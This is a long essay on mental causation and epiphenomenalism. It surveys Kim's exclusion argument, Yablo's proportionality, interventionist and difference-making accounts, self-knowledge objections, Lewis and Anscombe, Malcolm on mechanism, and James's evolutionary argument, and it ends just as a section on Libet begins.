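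The worry can also start from what thoughts are about. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth just like Earth, except that the clear, drinkable liquid there is XYZ instead of H₂O. Ana's twin there matches her internally, apart from the water in her cells. When Ana is thirsty, she wants water. Her twin, who has never come across water, wants XYZ. So what a desire is for depends partly on things outside the head. Tyler Burge argued that it can also depend on a person's social and linguistic surroundings, which would extend the point from desires for water to desires for exercise. Yet both women stretch out an arm in the same way, and it seems that only what is inside them could have moved it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Mental causation* illustrates the problem with Dretske's comparison to a vending machine. A coin is a genuine quarter because a United States mint produced it,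 but the machine responds only to the coin's physical features and would accept a good counterfeit just as readily.

The remaining argument, and the one philosophers now discuss most, relies on multiple realisation. A person and a shark can both be hungry for fish, though different neural activity underlies the hunger in each. The neural activity underlying a desire may also vary within one person. If Ana's brain is in one state when she wants exercise on Monday and in a slightly different one when she wants it on Thursday, then wanting exercise can't be the same property as being in either state. Philosophers say that each brain state realises the desire. But if the brain state is enough to get her walking, it is unclear what the desire adds.

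### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim spent decades turning that question into an argument. He started from a claim that nearly all physicalists accept, that the mental supervenes on the physical. Baltimore (2010), in *Defending the Piggyback Principle against Shapiro and Sober's Empirical Approach*, gives Kim's version: whenever something has a mental property, it has some physical property that guarantees the mental one. A dot-matrix print of the Mona Lisa is a common illustration. Once the dots are in place, so is the picture, and nobody can change the picture without changing some dots. The exclusion argument then has three premises:

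1. Causal closure: every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Distinctness: a mental property, such as wanting exercise, is not identical with any physical property.
3. No systematic overdetermination: behaviour does not regularly have a further cause on top of a sufficient one.

Ana's walk is a physical event, so by (1) it has a sufficient physical cause. If her wanting exercise also caused the walk, it would be a further cause by (2), but by (3) behaviour does not regularly have further causes. So her wanting exercise does not cause her to walk.

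In *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, Yablo illustrates the reasoning with a boy in a Ray Bradbury novel who stands in a cupola at dawn and orders the town to wake up. The courthouse clock strikes as he points, but its wheels had already guaranteed that it would, so his order contributed nothing. The same reasoning seems to apply to the boy's finger. Physical causes also guarantee its movement, and if his decision to point is distinct from them, the decision looks as irrelevant to the finger as his order was to the clock.

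Causal closure gets some of its support from physics. Descartes thought that the mind could change the direction of moving bodies without changing their speed, which his conservation law allowed because it covered only speed. Leibniz showed that what is conserved depends on direction too, and Helmholtz later added the conservation of energy. These laws don't quite exclude a non-physical influence, because a soul might redistribute the brain's energy without adding to it, as C. D. Broad pointed out. A simpler argument is that scientists have been very successful at finding physical causes of physical events and have never needed any other kind. Some writers reserve "closure" for the stronger principle that physical events have *only* physical causes, but Kim's argument does not need that principle.

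As for (3), a barn may burn down because lightning strikes just as someone drops a match, but this is rare. People act for reasons hundreds of times a day, and it would be an astonishing coincidence if two sufficient causes converged every time. This argument is persuasive when the causes are independent, as lightning and a dropped match are. Ana's wish and the brain state that realises it are not independent, and most replies to Kim rely on this difference.

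Kim added an earlier stage to the argument to rule out the possibility that mental events at least cause other mental events. Suppose that Ana's thought that she sits all day causes her decision to walk. The decision has a neural base, and once that base exists, so does the decision, whatever she was thinking beforehand. The thought can therefore cause the decision only by causing the decision's neural base. That base is physical, so the three premises apply to it. James had complained that on Huxley's theory one thought could never cause another. Kim reaches the same result without Huxley's assumption that mental events are something over and above brain events.

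Kim rejected the view that desires do nothing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epiphenomenalism, he wanted to show that physicalists who accept (2) face a choice of "reduction or causal impotence", and he considered the second option unacceptable.

### Denying closure or distinctness

A few philosophers reject (1). Lynne Rudder Baker argued that explaining behaviour by beliefs and desires is better established than any metaphysical principle, so if the two conflict, we should give up the principle. Emergentists hold that complex wholes such as brains have new powers that a purely physical account leaves out. This is a respectable reply, but it requires gaps in the physical causes of movement, and physiologists have not found any.

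Rejecting (2) is simpler. If wanting exercise just is having a certain neural property, there is only one cause, and nothing competes with it. Multiple realisation seems to rule out this identity, but Kim, David Lewis and others replied that it shows only that one name covers several properties. On their view, there is no such property as pain in general, but pain-in-humans is one physical property and pain-in-octopuses is another. Applied to desires, this view has a considerable drawback. If Ana and her sister both want exercise, most of us would say that they want it in the same sense and that this helps explain why both of them walk. But if their brains differ enough, the view implies that their desires have little in common except the name.

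John Heil and David Robb try to avoid this difficulty by distinguishing a type of property from its particular instances. Ana's wanting exercise this morning is one instance. It belongs to a mental type, which she shares with her sister, and to a neural type, which she may not share. This single instance causes her behaviour, so there is no separate mental cause for the neural one to exclude. Critics ask whether the instance has its effects because it is mental or because it is neural. Heil and Robb have a better answer to this than Davidson had. An event such as the soprano's song has many properties, and some of them, such as the meaning of her words, may play no part in its effects. An instance, however, is supposed to be a single property, all of which is causally active. This answer is convincing only if one accepts their account of properties.

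### The pigeon and the scarlet target

Stephen Yablo accepts (1) and (2) but thinks that (3) fails when one candidate cause is included in the other. In his best-known example, a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck only at red targets, and she pecks at a scarlet one. According to *Proportionality* (2021), Yablo thinks that "she pecked because it was red" is at least a better explanation than "she pecked because it was scarlet", and he also defends the stronger claim that the second explanation is false. It is too specific, because she would have pecked at any other shade of red too.

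Yablo makes this precise with the notion of screening off. One candidate cause, *x*, screens off another, *y*, if the effect would still have occurred had *x* occurred without *y*. If the target had been red but not scarlet, say crimson, Sophie would still have pecked, so its being red screens off its being scarlet. If it had been coloured but not red, say green, she would not have pecked, so its being coloured does not screen off its being red. Under Yablo's principle of proportionality, something counts as a cause only if nothing less specific that it includes screens it off, and only if it screens off anything more specific that includes it. Red meets both conditions, but scarlet fails the first. If Sophie had learned to peck only at scarlet, scarlet would pass and red would fail, because she would have ignored a crimson target.

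Ana's wish is supposed to be like the red, and the brain state that realises it like the scarlet. If she had wanted exercise through a slightly different pattern of neural activity, she would still have walked, so the wish screens off the exact pattern. If she had merely wanted something or other, she might well have stayed at home. The wish therefore seems well matched to her walking, though it would be a poor match for exactly where her left foot landed, which may well depend on the exact pattern.

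Some philosophers have used that contrast to give another reply to Kim, that mental and physical properties account for different things. When someone hails a cab, a physical property of their brain accounts for the precise sweep of the arm, and their belief accounts for the movement being a hailing. Some competition remains, because the precise sweep is enough to make the movement a hailing, and so the physical property seems to produce both. Defenders answer that the two causes are so closely connected that their having the same effect is no coincidence, and so this kind of overdetermination is not objectionable.

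Menzies, in *Mental Causation and the Determination Relation*, separates two claims in Yablo's reply. The first is that specific properties such as scarlet do not exclude general ones such as red, and the second is that mental properties are related to neural properties in the same or a similar way. Hardly anyone disputes the first claim. *Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) challenges the comparison with colours, arguing, for example, that different shades of red rule one another out but different physical realisers of a mental state need not. This shows that wishes are not related to brain states exactly as red is to scarlet. It is less of a problem for the screening-off test, which requires only that Ana could have had the same wish with a different brain state and would still have walked.

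### Changing a belief while holding the brain fixed

The interventionist theory of causation, which James Woodward set out most fully in 2003, explains causation in terms of possible experiments. Baumgartner quotes Woodward's definitions in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*. *X* is a direct cause of *Y*, relative to a set of variables, if some possible intervention on *X* would change *Y* or its probability while all the other variables in the set stay fixed. Like randomising the barometer dial, the intervention must take control of *X* away from its usual causes and must not be correlated with anything that causes *Y* by another route.

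Suppose a man eats carrots because he thinks they are healthy. If someone persuaded him that they were poisonous, he would stop, so his belief looks like a cause of his eating them. Altering the brain state that realises the belief would also stop him, so the brain state looks like a cause too. If both are causes, (3) is false, but this is not a problem.

Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober used Woodward's interventionist theory of causation to argue that it makes no sense to ask what a wish adds to the brain state that realises it, because nobody can remove the wish and leave that brain state unchanged. They also thought that interventions could reveal which physical effects mental properties have.

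Michael Baumgartner argues that Woodward's definitions instead count against mental causation. Suppose a physical state *P₁* realises a mental state *M₁*, and a later physical state *P₂* realises a mental state *M₂*. To show that *M₁* causes *P₂*, one would have to change *M₁* while holding *P₁* fixed. Supervenience makes this impossible, because *M₁* cannot change unless *P₁* does. Nor can any change to *M₁* be independent of *P₁*, which causes *P₂* by another route. So no intervention on *M₁* with respect to *P₂* is possible, and by Woodward's definition *M₁* does not cause *P₂*. On this argument, the impossibility that Shapiro and Sober had used to dismiss the complaint against mental causes is a reason to deny that there are any.

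Baumgartner doesn't believe the conclusion. He thinks that scientists should find out whether mental properties have physical effects, and that a definition that rules out such effects in advance must be too strict, unless (2) is at fault. Woodward replied in 2015 that an experimenter doesn't have to hold fixed what can't stay fixed. This amendment seems reasonable, since nobody testing whether a square peg jams in a hole would try to vary its shape while keeping every particle in place. The amended theory permits mental causes, but it gives no way to test whether the man's belief about carrots has effects of its own or only his brain state does. Every experiment that changes the belief also changes the brain state, so the result will be the same in either case. Baumgartner had anticipated this problem when he considered ways of loosening the theory.

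Christian List and Peter Menzies propose instead that a cause must make a difference to its effect. As Mathieson sets it out, *C* causes *E* if two conditionals are true: if *C* were to occur, *E* would occur, and if *C* were not to occur, *E* would not occur. Ana's wish plausibly meets both conditions. The exact pattern of activity in her brain meets the first but seems to fail the second, because without it she would probably have had the same wish through a slightly different pattern and walked anyway. On this account, the exclusion argument can be reversed, so that the wish is a cause and the brain state is excluded.

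If that is right, causal closure may fail, since the walk would have a sufficient physical condition but no physical cause. Menzies welcomed this reversal. Others point out that whether it holds depends on the case. If a slight change in the brain would have changed what the person did, the mental and physical states both make a difference, so both are causes.

On David Lewis's standard account of counterfactuals, the conditional "if *C* were to occur, *E* would occur" is automatically true whenever *C* and *E* both actually happen. Scarlet would then meet this condition along with red in Sophie's case, and so would many other properties. List and Menzies therefore adjust the account so that the conditional must also hold in some nearby possible situations. *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* (2021) raises the technical objection that this adjustment adds a free parameter that they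 do not explain. Mathieson also mentions the philosopher Alan Hájek's objection that "would" is too strong for most real causes. Wanting exercise makes Ana more likely to walk but doesn't guarantee that she will, so Mathieson suggests stating the conditions in terms of probability instead.

### Shared powers and borrowed relevance

Sydney Shoemaker replies to Kim by considering what properties enable things to do. Suppose that several different neural states could realise Ana's belief that she sits all day, and that each would lead, by its own route, to some neural state that realises her decision to walk. These states all have the power to lead to the decision, though each can do other things too, such as producing a particular trace on an electrode. On Shoemaker's view, the belief's powers are just the powers that its realisers share.

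Overdetermination then looks harmless, because the belief's contribution is part of the brain state's contribution. When Gus steps on Lilian's toe, both Gus and his foot hurt her, but nobody would call this a coincidence, since his foot is part of him. Kim objected that Shoemaker assumes what he needs to prove, that the belief has any powers at all. The objection seems fair, because the subset view explains how a belief could be a cause without competing with the brain, but gives no reason to think that beliefs are causes.

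Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit concede more. They distinguish causal efficacy, which belongs only to the physical properties that produce behaviour, from a weaker causal relevance. A mental property is causally relevant if its presence ensures that some efficacious property is present. They call an explanation that cites such a property a program explanation. We learn from "She wanted exercise" that Ana would have walked even if her neurons had fired a little differently, which a description of her neurons would leave out. Jackson and Pettit can accept all three of Kim's premises, provided that "cause" in them means an efficacious cause. But an epiphenomenalist could accept the same account and still insist that the wish produces nothing.

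### How could a meaning matter?

These replies mostly leave the Twin Earth problem unsolved. Even if Ana's desire for water causes her to reach for a glass, it seems to do so through features she shares with her twin, and wanting *water* is not one of them.

Jerry Fodor looked for "narrow content", a kind of content that internally identical thinkers would have to share, but gave up because it was so hard to say what it was. The entry *Mental causation* compares it to a "narrow value" that a quarter would share with a perfect counterfeit, and it is unclear what that value would be. Another suggestion is to reconsider what needs explaining. Ana reaches for water and her twin never does, and perhaps the fact that Ana's desire is for water explains this difference. However, her movement counts as reaching for water only because a desire for water caused it, so the connection between the desire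 and the movement may only reflect how we describe them.

Yablo wants to show that content matters even to the movement that Ana and her twin share. His example is that he gets anxious whenever he believes he is in Paris. He could think of himself as being there in indefinitely many ways, and no description of his inner states that left out Paris would pick out just the ones that make him anxious. His belief about Paris therefore matches the anxiety better than any purely internal state does. This is a good answer where the inner states vary this much, but it is less clear that they do when Ana simply reaches for a drink.

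Fred Dretske accepted that only a state's internal features matter at the moment when it moves the body, but he thought that its meaning had an effect earlier. To explain how, he first changed what counts as behaviour. Suppose Lilian raises her hand to get the teacher's attention. Dretske identified her behaviour with the whole process in which her belief and desire make her hand go up, whereas most philosophers identify it with the raising of the hand, which her belief and desire cause. The *triggering cause* of this process is whatever set it off on a particular occasion. Its *structuring cause* explains why that state in her brain makes her hand go up, instead of doing something else or nothing, and lies in what she has learned.

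Before Sophie was trained, a state of her visual system reliably occurred when something red was in front of her. In Dretske's terms, the state indicated red. It had no special connection with pecking. The trainer then rewarded her for pecking at red targets, and because the state indicated red, this training made it a trigger for pecking. It now triggers a peck through its electrical and chemical properties alone, but it has that role because of what it indicated. If it had indicated green, some other state would be making her peck at red. On this account, what a state means can explain why it moves the body as it does, even though its meaning is never an additional cause at the time of the movement.

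Critics doubt that meaning played a part even during the training. Sophie's neurons responded only to one another's local features then too, and her brain had no separate access to the fact that a state indicated red. Dretske could reply that the wiring still depended on that fact, since the rewards would not have followed the state if it had not occurred with red targets. His account then relies, as several of the replies to Kim do, on the view that such dependence is enough for causal relevance. A more awkward objection is that Dretske seems to have explained only why what Lilian believes mattered when she was learning, whereas we think it also matters when she raises her hand today. His account also fits habits better than new thoughts. If Ana read last night that walking helps people sleep and sets out this morning for that reason, her new belief has had no training period in which its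 content could lead it to control her legs.

### Is production the only real causation?

Epiphenomenalists can answer most of these replies by distinguishing what behaviour depends on from what produces it. Kim took a cause to be "something that produces, or generates, or brings about its effects". Suppose a knife casts a shadow as it cuts someone. Without the shadow there would have been no wound, since there would have been no knife, but the shadow did not produce the wound. If Yablo, Woodward, or List and Menzies show only that behaviour depends on people's reasons, the epiphenomenalist can agree and say that the dependence is of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epiphenomenalism, epiphenomenalists may grant that mental states are causes in some weaker sense and still consider their view vindicated if only the brain's physical activity produces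 behaviour.

Someone could remove the knife's shadow by shining a light from another angle, and the knife would go on cutting. The shadow therefore fails Woodward's test, as the jammed barometer did. Nobody can remove Ana's wish and leave its realiser in place, which weakens the analogy between the wish and the shadow. Loewer also denies that contemporary physics has any use for the idea that causes produce their effects. If he is right, it would be odd for production to be the only real causation and to be found only in physics.

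Another problem is where the argument stops. Almost everything scientists study above the level of physics can exist in many physical forms. If (1) and (3) make Ana's wish idle because its realiser is enough, then by parallel reasoning the property of being a heart is idle too, and so is the property of being a fault line. The argument seems to reach the neurons as well. Many different arrangements of particles would count as the same neuron firing, and each would be sufficient for what happens next. So an epiphenomenalist who says that Ana's neurons, but not her wish, move her legs needs a reason to stop the argument at the neurons.

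Fodor, Baker and others find it reassuring that hearts face the same problem, since nobody seriously doubts that hearts pump blood. Antony warns against taking too much comfort from this, because the causal powers we credit to biological properties can be questioned too. Kim thought the comparison missed the point, which was to explain *how* mental properties could be causes, not just to insist that they are. He was right that the comparison does not solve the problem, but it does change what we should conclude from the argument. If Ana's wish is idle only in the sense that her heart and neurons are, we may learn something about causation from the argument, but it gives us no grounds for singling out people's reasons. Felt qualities, such as the painfulness of pain, may be different, because it is less clear that they consist in what a state does.

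### Wanting exercise and knowing that one wants it

Almost all of this concerns beliefs and desires, not people's awareness of them. A successful reply to Kim would show at most that Ana's desire can cause her to walk by virtue of being a desire for exercise. It would not show that her awareness of the desire adds anything.

Yablo's test makes the question clear. Wanting exercise and being aware of that desire includes wanting exercise, much as being scarlet includes being red. If Ana would have walked just as reliably without noticing what she wanted, her desire screens off the combination of desire and awareness, and the awareness is surplus detail, like the target's exact shade. If she would have forgotten to walk if the thought of exercise hadn't crossed her mind, the desire alone was not enough, and her awareness made a difference.

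The exclusion argument adds no new difficulty for access consciousness. Ana's desire is access-conscious because of what it can do, which is inform her reports and plans. Various neural arrangements could presumably realise this availability, so whatever reply works for the desire should work for its availability too. Availability is also easier to test in one respect. A belief cannot change while its realiser stays the same, but a person can have a desire without being aware of it, so an experimenter could in principle vary Ana's awareness while her desire for exercise stayed the same. This would also change the brain state that realises the awareness, and Kim's question could be asked again about the awareness and that brain state. But if Ana walked more often when she was aware of the desire, her awareness would have as good a claim to be a cause as the desire does.

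## Can one consistently argue that reasons do nothing?

Some philosophers think we don't need to refute the exclusion argument, because nobody can consistently accept its conclusion. If pains have no effects, we seem to learn nothing about pain from people's reports of it. And if reasons never cause beliefs, no reason has caused anyone to believe in epiphenomenalism.

### Mary sees a tomato

The charge that epiphenomenalism undermines itself is most pressing for people who think that qualia do nothing. Qualia are felt qualities, such as the painfulness of a toothache or the look of something red. The best-known argument that they are non-physical comes from Frank Jackson's 1982 article "Epiphenomenal Qualia". Jackson imagines Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour and vision. When she leaves and sees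 a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, Jackson concluded that this must be a non-physical fact. If causal closure is true and behaviour does not regularly have extra causes, the quality Mary discovers has no effect on what she or anyone else does.

Jackson has since become a physicalist, as Strøm-Hansen notes in *Epiphenomenalism and Knowledge* (2021). David Chalmers, who also argued that experience is something beyond the physical, wrote in 1996 that epiphenomenalism is counterintuitive but not obviously false, and that we should accept it if a sound argument leads to it. He has grown more sympathetic to the view that physics describes only the causal structure of matter, and that experience belongs to what matter is like in itself. Experience might then have a causal role. William Robinson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia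 of Philosophy entry on epiphenomenalism, doubts that this view gives our sensations any more of a causal role than epiphenomenalism does.

Beliefs and desires are easier to explain in terms of the brain than sensations are. Robinson (2003), in *Epiphenomenalism, Naturally*, compares beliefs and desires to pumps. A pump's parts, like a heart's, account for everything it does, but it would be absurd to conclude that pumps don't move water. He finds no equally plausible account of the pink of an afterimage, which doesn't seem to be a pattern of firing neurons.

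### "My tooth hurts"

Suppose that Ana has a toothache and says so. According to the epiphenomenalist, events in her brain cause her to speak, and the ache plays no part. It seems that she would then have said the same thing without the ache, in which case her words are no evidence of it. This objection relies on the premise that a report of an experience can express knowledge only if the experience helped to cause the report. Given that premise, epiphenomenalists can't know about their own experiences. They need this knowledge because without it Mary could not tell that she had learned anything, and nobody could have found out which brain events go with which experiences.

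Robinson rejects the premise, which he thinks is tempting because it is true of perception. In Strøm-Hansen's example, someone who judges that there is a penguin in the bathtub doesn't know it unless the penguin had something to do with the judgement. But we don't perceive our pains the way we perceive penguins. A penguin can look different from how it is, while the way it looks has no further appearance of its own.

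His positive case is easiest to follow as a diagram. Three brain events, *P₁*, *P₂* and *P₃*, are drawn in a row, with an arrow from each to the next and a last arrow from *P₃* to the words "My tooth hurts". The epiphenomenalist adds an arrow from *P₁* to the ache, and no arrow leaves the ache. Someone who believes that a non-physical ache acts on the brain instead replaces the arrow from *P₁* to *P₂* with one from *P₁* to the ache and another from the ache to *P₂*. The two diagrams are the same from *P₂* onwards.

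Even in the second diagram, the ache does not act directly on *P₃*, and nothing about *P₃* shows which route led to it. Robinson argues that *P₃* is a good indication of the ache because it would not be occurring unless the ache had just occurred. This is true in both diagrams. In the first, if the ache had been absent, *P₁* would have been absent too, so Ana would not have made the report. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm in the same way. Something else could occasionally set off *P₂* and produce a false report, but that can happen in either diagram.

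Epiphenomenalists can use the same reasoning to explain how we learn about other people's pains. Ana's friend can infer from her groaning that her brain is in the sort of state that produces both groans and aches in people generally, even though, on their view, the ache doesn't cause the groaning.

Still, if someone could remove only the ache, as one can jam the barometer's needle, Ana would go on complaining about her tooth. Critics doubt that her complaint expresses knowledge of the ache if she would make it without the ache. An epiphenomenalist can reply that nobody can remove only the ache without breaking the laws that link brains to experiences, and that we don't usually require knowledge to survive a change in the laws of nature.

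Dwayne Moore objects that two effects of one cause may have nothing to do with each other. Suppose a twig hits a rock in a stream and knocks off two grains of sand. One grain stops at the left bank, and the other floats down the right fork and catches on a log. Where the first grain stops is irrelevant to where the second does. Strøm-Hansen answers that the grains end up where they do by chance, whereas a law is supposed to guarantee that the brain event behind Ana's report also produces an ache. If a law did link the grains' positions, we could learn where one was by finding the other. It would be strange to deny that this was knowledge just because neither grain had pushed the other.

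Part of Robinson's defence fails. He argued in 2006 that the causal requirement leads to a regress, because knowing about a pain would take a second mental event that the pain causes, knowing about that event would take a third, and so on. Strøm-Hansen, who otherwise sides with him, points out that the pain can cause a belief about it without the person having to know about the belief.

Another defence is that we can know facts that cause nothing. McGinn's *Epiphenomenal Facts* lists mathematical and ethical facts as examples. We know that two plus two is four, though not through introspection. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even Dieter Birnbacher, who defends epiphenomenalism on this point, concedes that it remains plausible that what we know through perception or introspection must cause our knowledge of it.

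Chalmers drops the comparison with signs and barometers. In his view, a person is directly acquainted with an experience by having it, and this acquaintance justifies the belief that one is having it. The experience is even part of the belief. A zombie, meaning a physical duplicate of Ana with no experiences, would say "My tooth hurts" the same way but would lack Ana's justification. This accounts for what Ana knows while her tooth hurts. It remains a little mysterious why her mouth produces the right words, since acquaintance doesn't move it. To explain that, Chalmers needs the same laws as Robinson.

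### Remembering last week's toothache

Epiphenomenalists think that the laws linking brain events to experiences are separate from the laws of physics, so there could be a world with our physics and no such laws. Michael Pauen asked in 2006 how they could know that we don't live in that world. They would need evidence that experiences have regularly accompanied certain brain events, and for that they have to rely on memory. But if experiences have no effects, they leave no traces. Ana's memory of last week's toothache would then come from last week's brain events, and she would have the same memory if the tooth had itched or if she had felt nothing. She couldn't check what she felt before, even if she always knows what she is feeling now.

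Alexander Staudacher replied that this is like demanding proof that one is not a brain in a vat. Nobody can give such a proof, yet we still know about tables and chairs, and physicists do their work without it. He added that similar doubts arise for people who think experiences do have effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests such a doubt for physicalists. Perhaps an experience is a brain property combined with a phase of the moon, while memories depend on the brain property alone. Our experiences would then change over the month, and again no memory could reveal it.

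Staudacher's reply seems to save epiphenomenalists from self-refutation. However, most of us think we remember a toothache partly because it hurt, and epiphenomenalists have to deny this. They can say only that the pain and the memory have a common cause.

This dispute concerns the half of claim (2) about what a desire feels like. It doesn't apply to access consciousness, which includes being available for report. Researchers who ask people when they became aware of an urge to move likewise assume that awareness can affect a report. Ana's access to her desire for exercise could still play no part in making her go out. If her desire is realised in her brain, as in claim (1), it can cause her to say that she has it, but it remains unclear whether it does so because it is a desire for exercise. The argument doesn't affect claim (3), since Ana may know that she wants exercise and be wrong in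 thinking that this is why she walks.

Robinson has a more radical view of how people know what they think. He thinks that when Ana says "I walk for the exercise", her brain usually produces that content as she speaks, without copying it from an earlier thought. If sensible speech had to copy an earlier representation, that representation would have to copy a still earlier one, so at some point the brain must produce a content without copying it, and it may as well do so in speech. On his account, Ana's words express what she thinks if they fit with the rest of what she says and does. Robinson counts confabulation, in which people give false accounts of their reasons in good faith, as a case where the words fail to fit. But "for the exercise" might fit well with everything else about Ana even if she actually walks to avoid her colleague.

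### Lewis and Anscombe on believing for a reason

Anyone who argues for epiphenomenalism presumably hopes that people will come to believe it because of the argument. In a chapter of *Miracles* (1947), C. S. Lewis raised a similar problem for naturalism, the view that nature is all there is. He argued that if naturalism is true, irrational causes fully explain all our thoughts, and that we shouldn't trust thoughts explained in this way. We would then have no reason to trust any argument, including an argument for naturalism.

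Elizabeth Anscombe answered C. S. Lewis at Oxford's Socratic Club on 2 February 1948. According to Smilde's (2011) reconstruction in *What Lewis Really Did to Miracles*, she agreed that naturalism was untenable but thought Lewis's argument against it was bad. She argued that he had confused irrational causes with non-rational ones. If we learn that a man thinks his neighbours are poisoning him because he has a fever, we have grounds to distrust his belief, since fevers are known to produce silly beliefs. The firing of neurons gives us no such grounds, because it is neither reasonable nor unreasonable and lies behind both good and bad thinking.

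She also warned Lewis that "because" can introduce either the grounds of a belief, as in "He believes it because the evidence supports it", or a cause, as in "he believes it because such-and-such happened in his brain". She held that if a man has good reasons for a belief and they are really his, his thought is rational "whatever causal statements we make about him".

Lewis accepted the distinction between irrational and non-rational causes. For the 1960 edition he replaced ten paragraphs of the chapter with twenty-five new ones, in which he separated the two senses of "because". But he now asked what a belief's grounds have to do with why it occurs, if earlier events are enough to bring it about. Anscombe thought the new version much better, and in 1981 she wrote that his question still had no answer.

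Anscombe's own reply depends on what it takes for reasons to be "really his". A juror might hear strong evidence against a defendant and be able to recite all of it, yet believe the defendant is guilty because of his accent, not because of the evidence. Reppert (2007), in *Anscombe's concession to Lewis*, makes the general point that calling reasons someone's own already says something about what produces and sustains the belief. This is Davidson's challenge applied to beliefs rather than actions. Anscombe might have answered it as she later did for actions, by appealing to how the juror understands her own thinking, but the juror sincerely believes she is following the evidence.

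Anscombe was right that a belief can have entirely physical causes and still be reasonable. Every step inside a pocket calculator is physical, and we trust the result because somebody arranged the circuits so that the steps follow the arithmetic. But she did not show that a belief could be reasonable if grasping the evidence made no difference to whether the person held it. Physicalists who think that a belief can cause another belief by virtue of its content can therefore answer Lewis, while epiphenomenalists about content can answer him only if they can explain what else makes a reason a person's own.

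### Can anyone assert it?

Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, drew a more drastic conclusion. He imagined a complete theory of the nervous system that explains every movement of the human body, except those due to outside forces, without referring to purposes. He used "mechanism" for the view that some such theory is true.

Suppose the wind blows a man's hat onto a roof and he climbs a ladder to get it. Malcolm argued that if the man's neural states were enough to move him up the ladder, he would have climbed it even without wanting the hat. The same would hold for everything anyone does, so intentions would never explain any movement. The mechanist could not reply that people have intentions without effects, because part of what it means to intend to climb a ladder is that one climbs it if nothing gets in the way. Malcolm concluded that intentions that never led to anything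 would not be intentions, and so if mechanism is true, nobody intends anything.

To assert something is to utter a sentence intentionally, so anyone who asserts mechanism provides a counterexample to it. Malcolm compared this with saying "I am unconscious", which is absurd for the speaker, though other people can say it of him truthfully. Mechanism applies to everyone, so nobody is in a position to assert it truthfully. Malcolm also argued that a mechanist could not have rational grounds for asserting anything, since having grounds also requires intentional speech or action. A mechanist could be consistent only by exempting himself from the theory.

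Malcolm acknowledged that none of this makes mechanism false. It might have been true of every creature in the universe, but then none of them could have asserted it.

Most physicalists would reject the inference that the man would have climbed the ladder even without his intention. The state of a torch's atoms is enough to make it shine, but it doesn't follow that the torch would have shone without its battery, because the battery is made of some of those atoms. Likewise, the man could not lose his intention without some change in his brain, and he might then stay on the ground. Malcolm considered a version of this reply that identifies the intention with a brain state. He rejected it because he could make no sense of looking for an intention's location in the brain, or of discovering that having an intention and being in a neural state are the same property. The view that brain states realise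 intentions requires neither. In a postscript, Malcolm admitted that he had not really proved that a complete neural explanation rules out a purposive one.

Malcolm's argument is more successful against Huxley's kind of epiphenomenalist, who says that one brain state causes the intention and the climbing separately. Malcolm objected that the brain state could then just as well have caused the climbing together with an intention *not* to climb. Everybody could even always do exactly what they intended not to do. This is hard to make sense of, because we would then have no reason to call those states intentions.

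Lewis's and Malcolm's arguments therefore apply to claim (1) and to the older view that beliefs and desires cause nothing, but not to claim (2). Ana could accept a conclusion because she had understood the premises, even if her awareness of understanding them contributed nothing. Claim (4) offers a way to escape the arguments, since someone who thinks that giving reasons is different from giving causes can say that epiphenomenalists have reasons like everyone else.

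Claim (3) is awkward only in its most extreme form. If a psychologist holds that people are *always* wrong about why they believe and do things, her theory also applies to her own account of why she believes it. If she says her data convinced her, the theory implies that they did not. But she can consistently hold that people are often wrong about their reasons, or that Ana is wrong about hers.

### Why burns don't feel nice

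Malcolm's worry about mismatched intentions resembles an earlier one in William James's writings on evolution. Jackson answered James's simpler argument, that an evolved consciousness must be useful, by pointing out that selection also produces useless by-products. A polar bear's heavy coat slows it down, but a warm coat has to be heavy, and the warmth is worth the lost speed. Experience might similarly be a by-product of having a useful brain.

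The comparison with thick fur is weaker than it looks, because we understand why such fur is heavy but have little idea why a capable brain must have experiences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the epiphenomenalist to a company that claims to ignore religion in hiring, although all its employees share the same one. The company may be telling the truth, but its claim calls for further explanation.

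The by-product answer doesn't explain why, as James noticed, things that are good for us generally feel pleasant and things that harm us feel unpleasant. If feelings do nothing, people could have found eating agonising and burns delightful, yet still eaten regularly and kept away from fires, since their brains would have moved them just as before. Selection could not have removed such people, because they would have behaved and survived exactly as we do. It would then be a huge coincidence that what feels good is usually good for us.

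In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Robinson replies by distinguishing two systems in the brain. Events in the sensory system cause feelings such as tastes, and events in the reward system make an animal continue or repeat whatever led to them. Selection can act on both systems, and it will favour animals in which nourishing food sets off reward events. Robinson proposes that the word "pleasure" refers to whatever these reward events cause in consciousness. If so, pleasure must accompany useful things, because the reward events do.

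This explains why useful things cause the feeling we call pleasure, but James wanted to know why that feeling is a nice one. On Robinson's definition, if reward events had caused the feeling we now have when we burn a hand, that feeling would have been pleasure. Someone who finds this incredible will think Robinson has settled what the word "pleasure" refers to without explaining the lucky match between useful things and nice feelings. Robinson could insist that there is no niceness beyond the link with reward, but then it becomes less clear that pleasure is a quality with no causal role. Physicalists have an easier time. If being in pain just is being in a state that makes an animal avoid things, animals could never have avoided burns while finding them delightful, so natural selection did not have to rule this out.

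Like the argument from self-knowledge, James's argument concerns the phenomenal half of claim (2), but it covers even less of that half. Only feelings that are good or bad have a fit that needs explaining. If red had looked the way green does, and green the way red does, no one's experience of ripe tomatoes would have been less appropriate. The argument also does not support the idea that people know their own motives. Ana's relief at not meeting her colleague may be pleasant, useful and fully effective in getting her to walk, even if she tells her friend that she walks for the exercise.

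## Does the brain settle an act before the person decides?

In his exclusion argument, Kim accepts that the brain state behind a decision moves the body, but questions what the decision itself could add. Some neuroscientists and psychologists make the more drastic claim that a conscious decision and the brain state behind it both come too late to move the body, because unconscious brain activity has already started the movement. Mele (2018), in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism*, calls this view scientific epiphenomenalism. If it is true, Ana's conscious decision to set out for work does not cause her movements, even if Kim's critics are right.

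### Libet's clock

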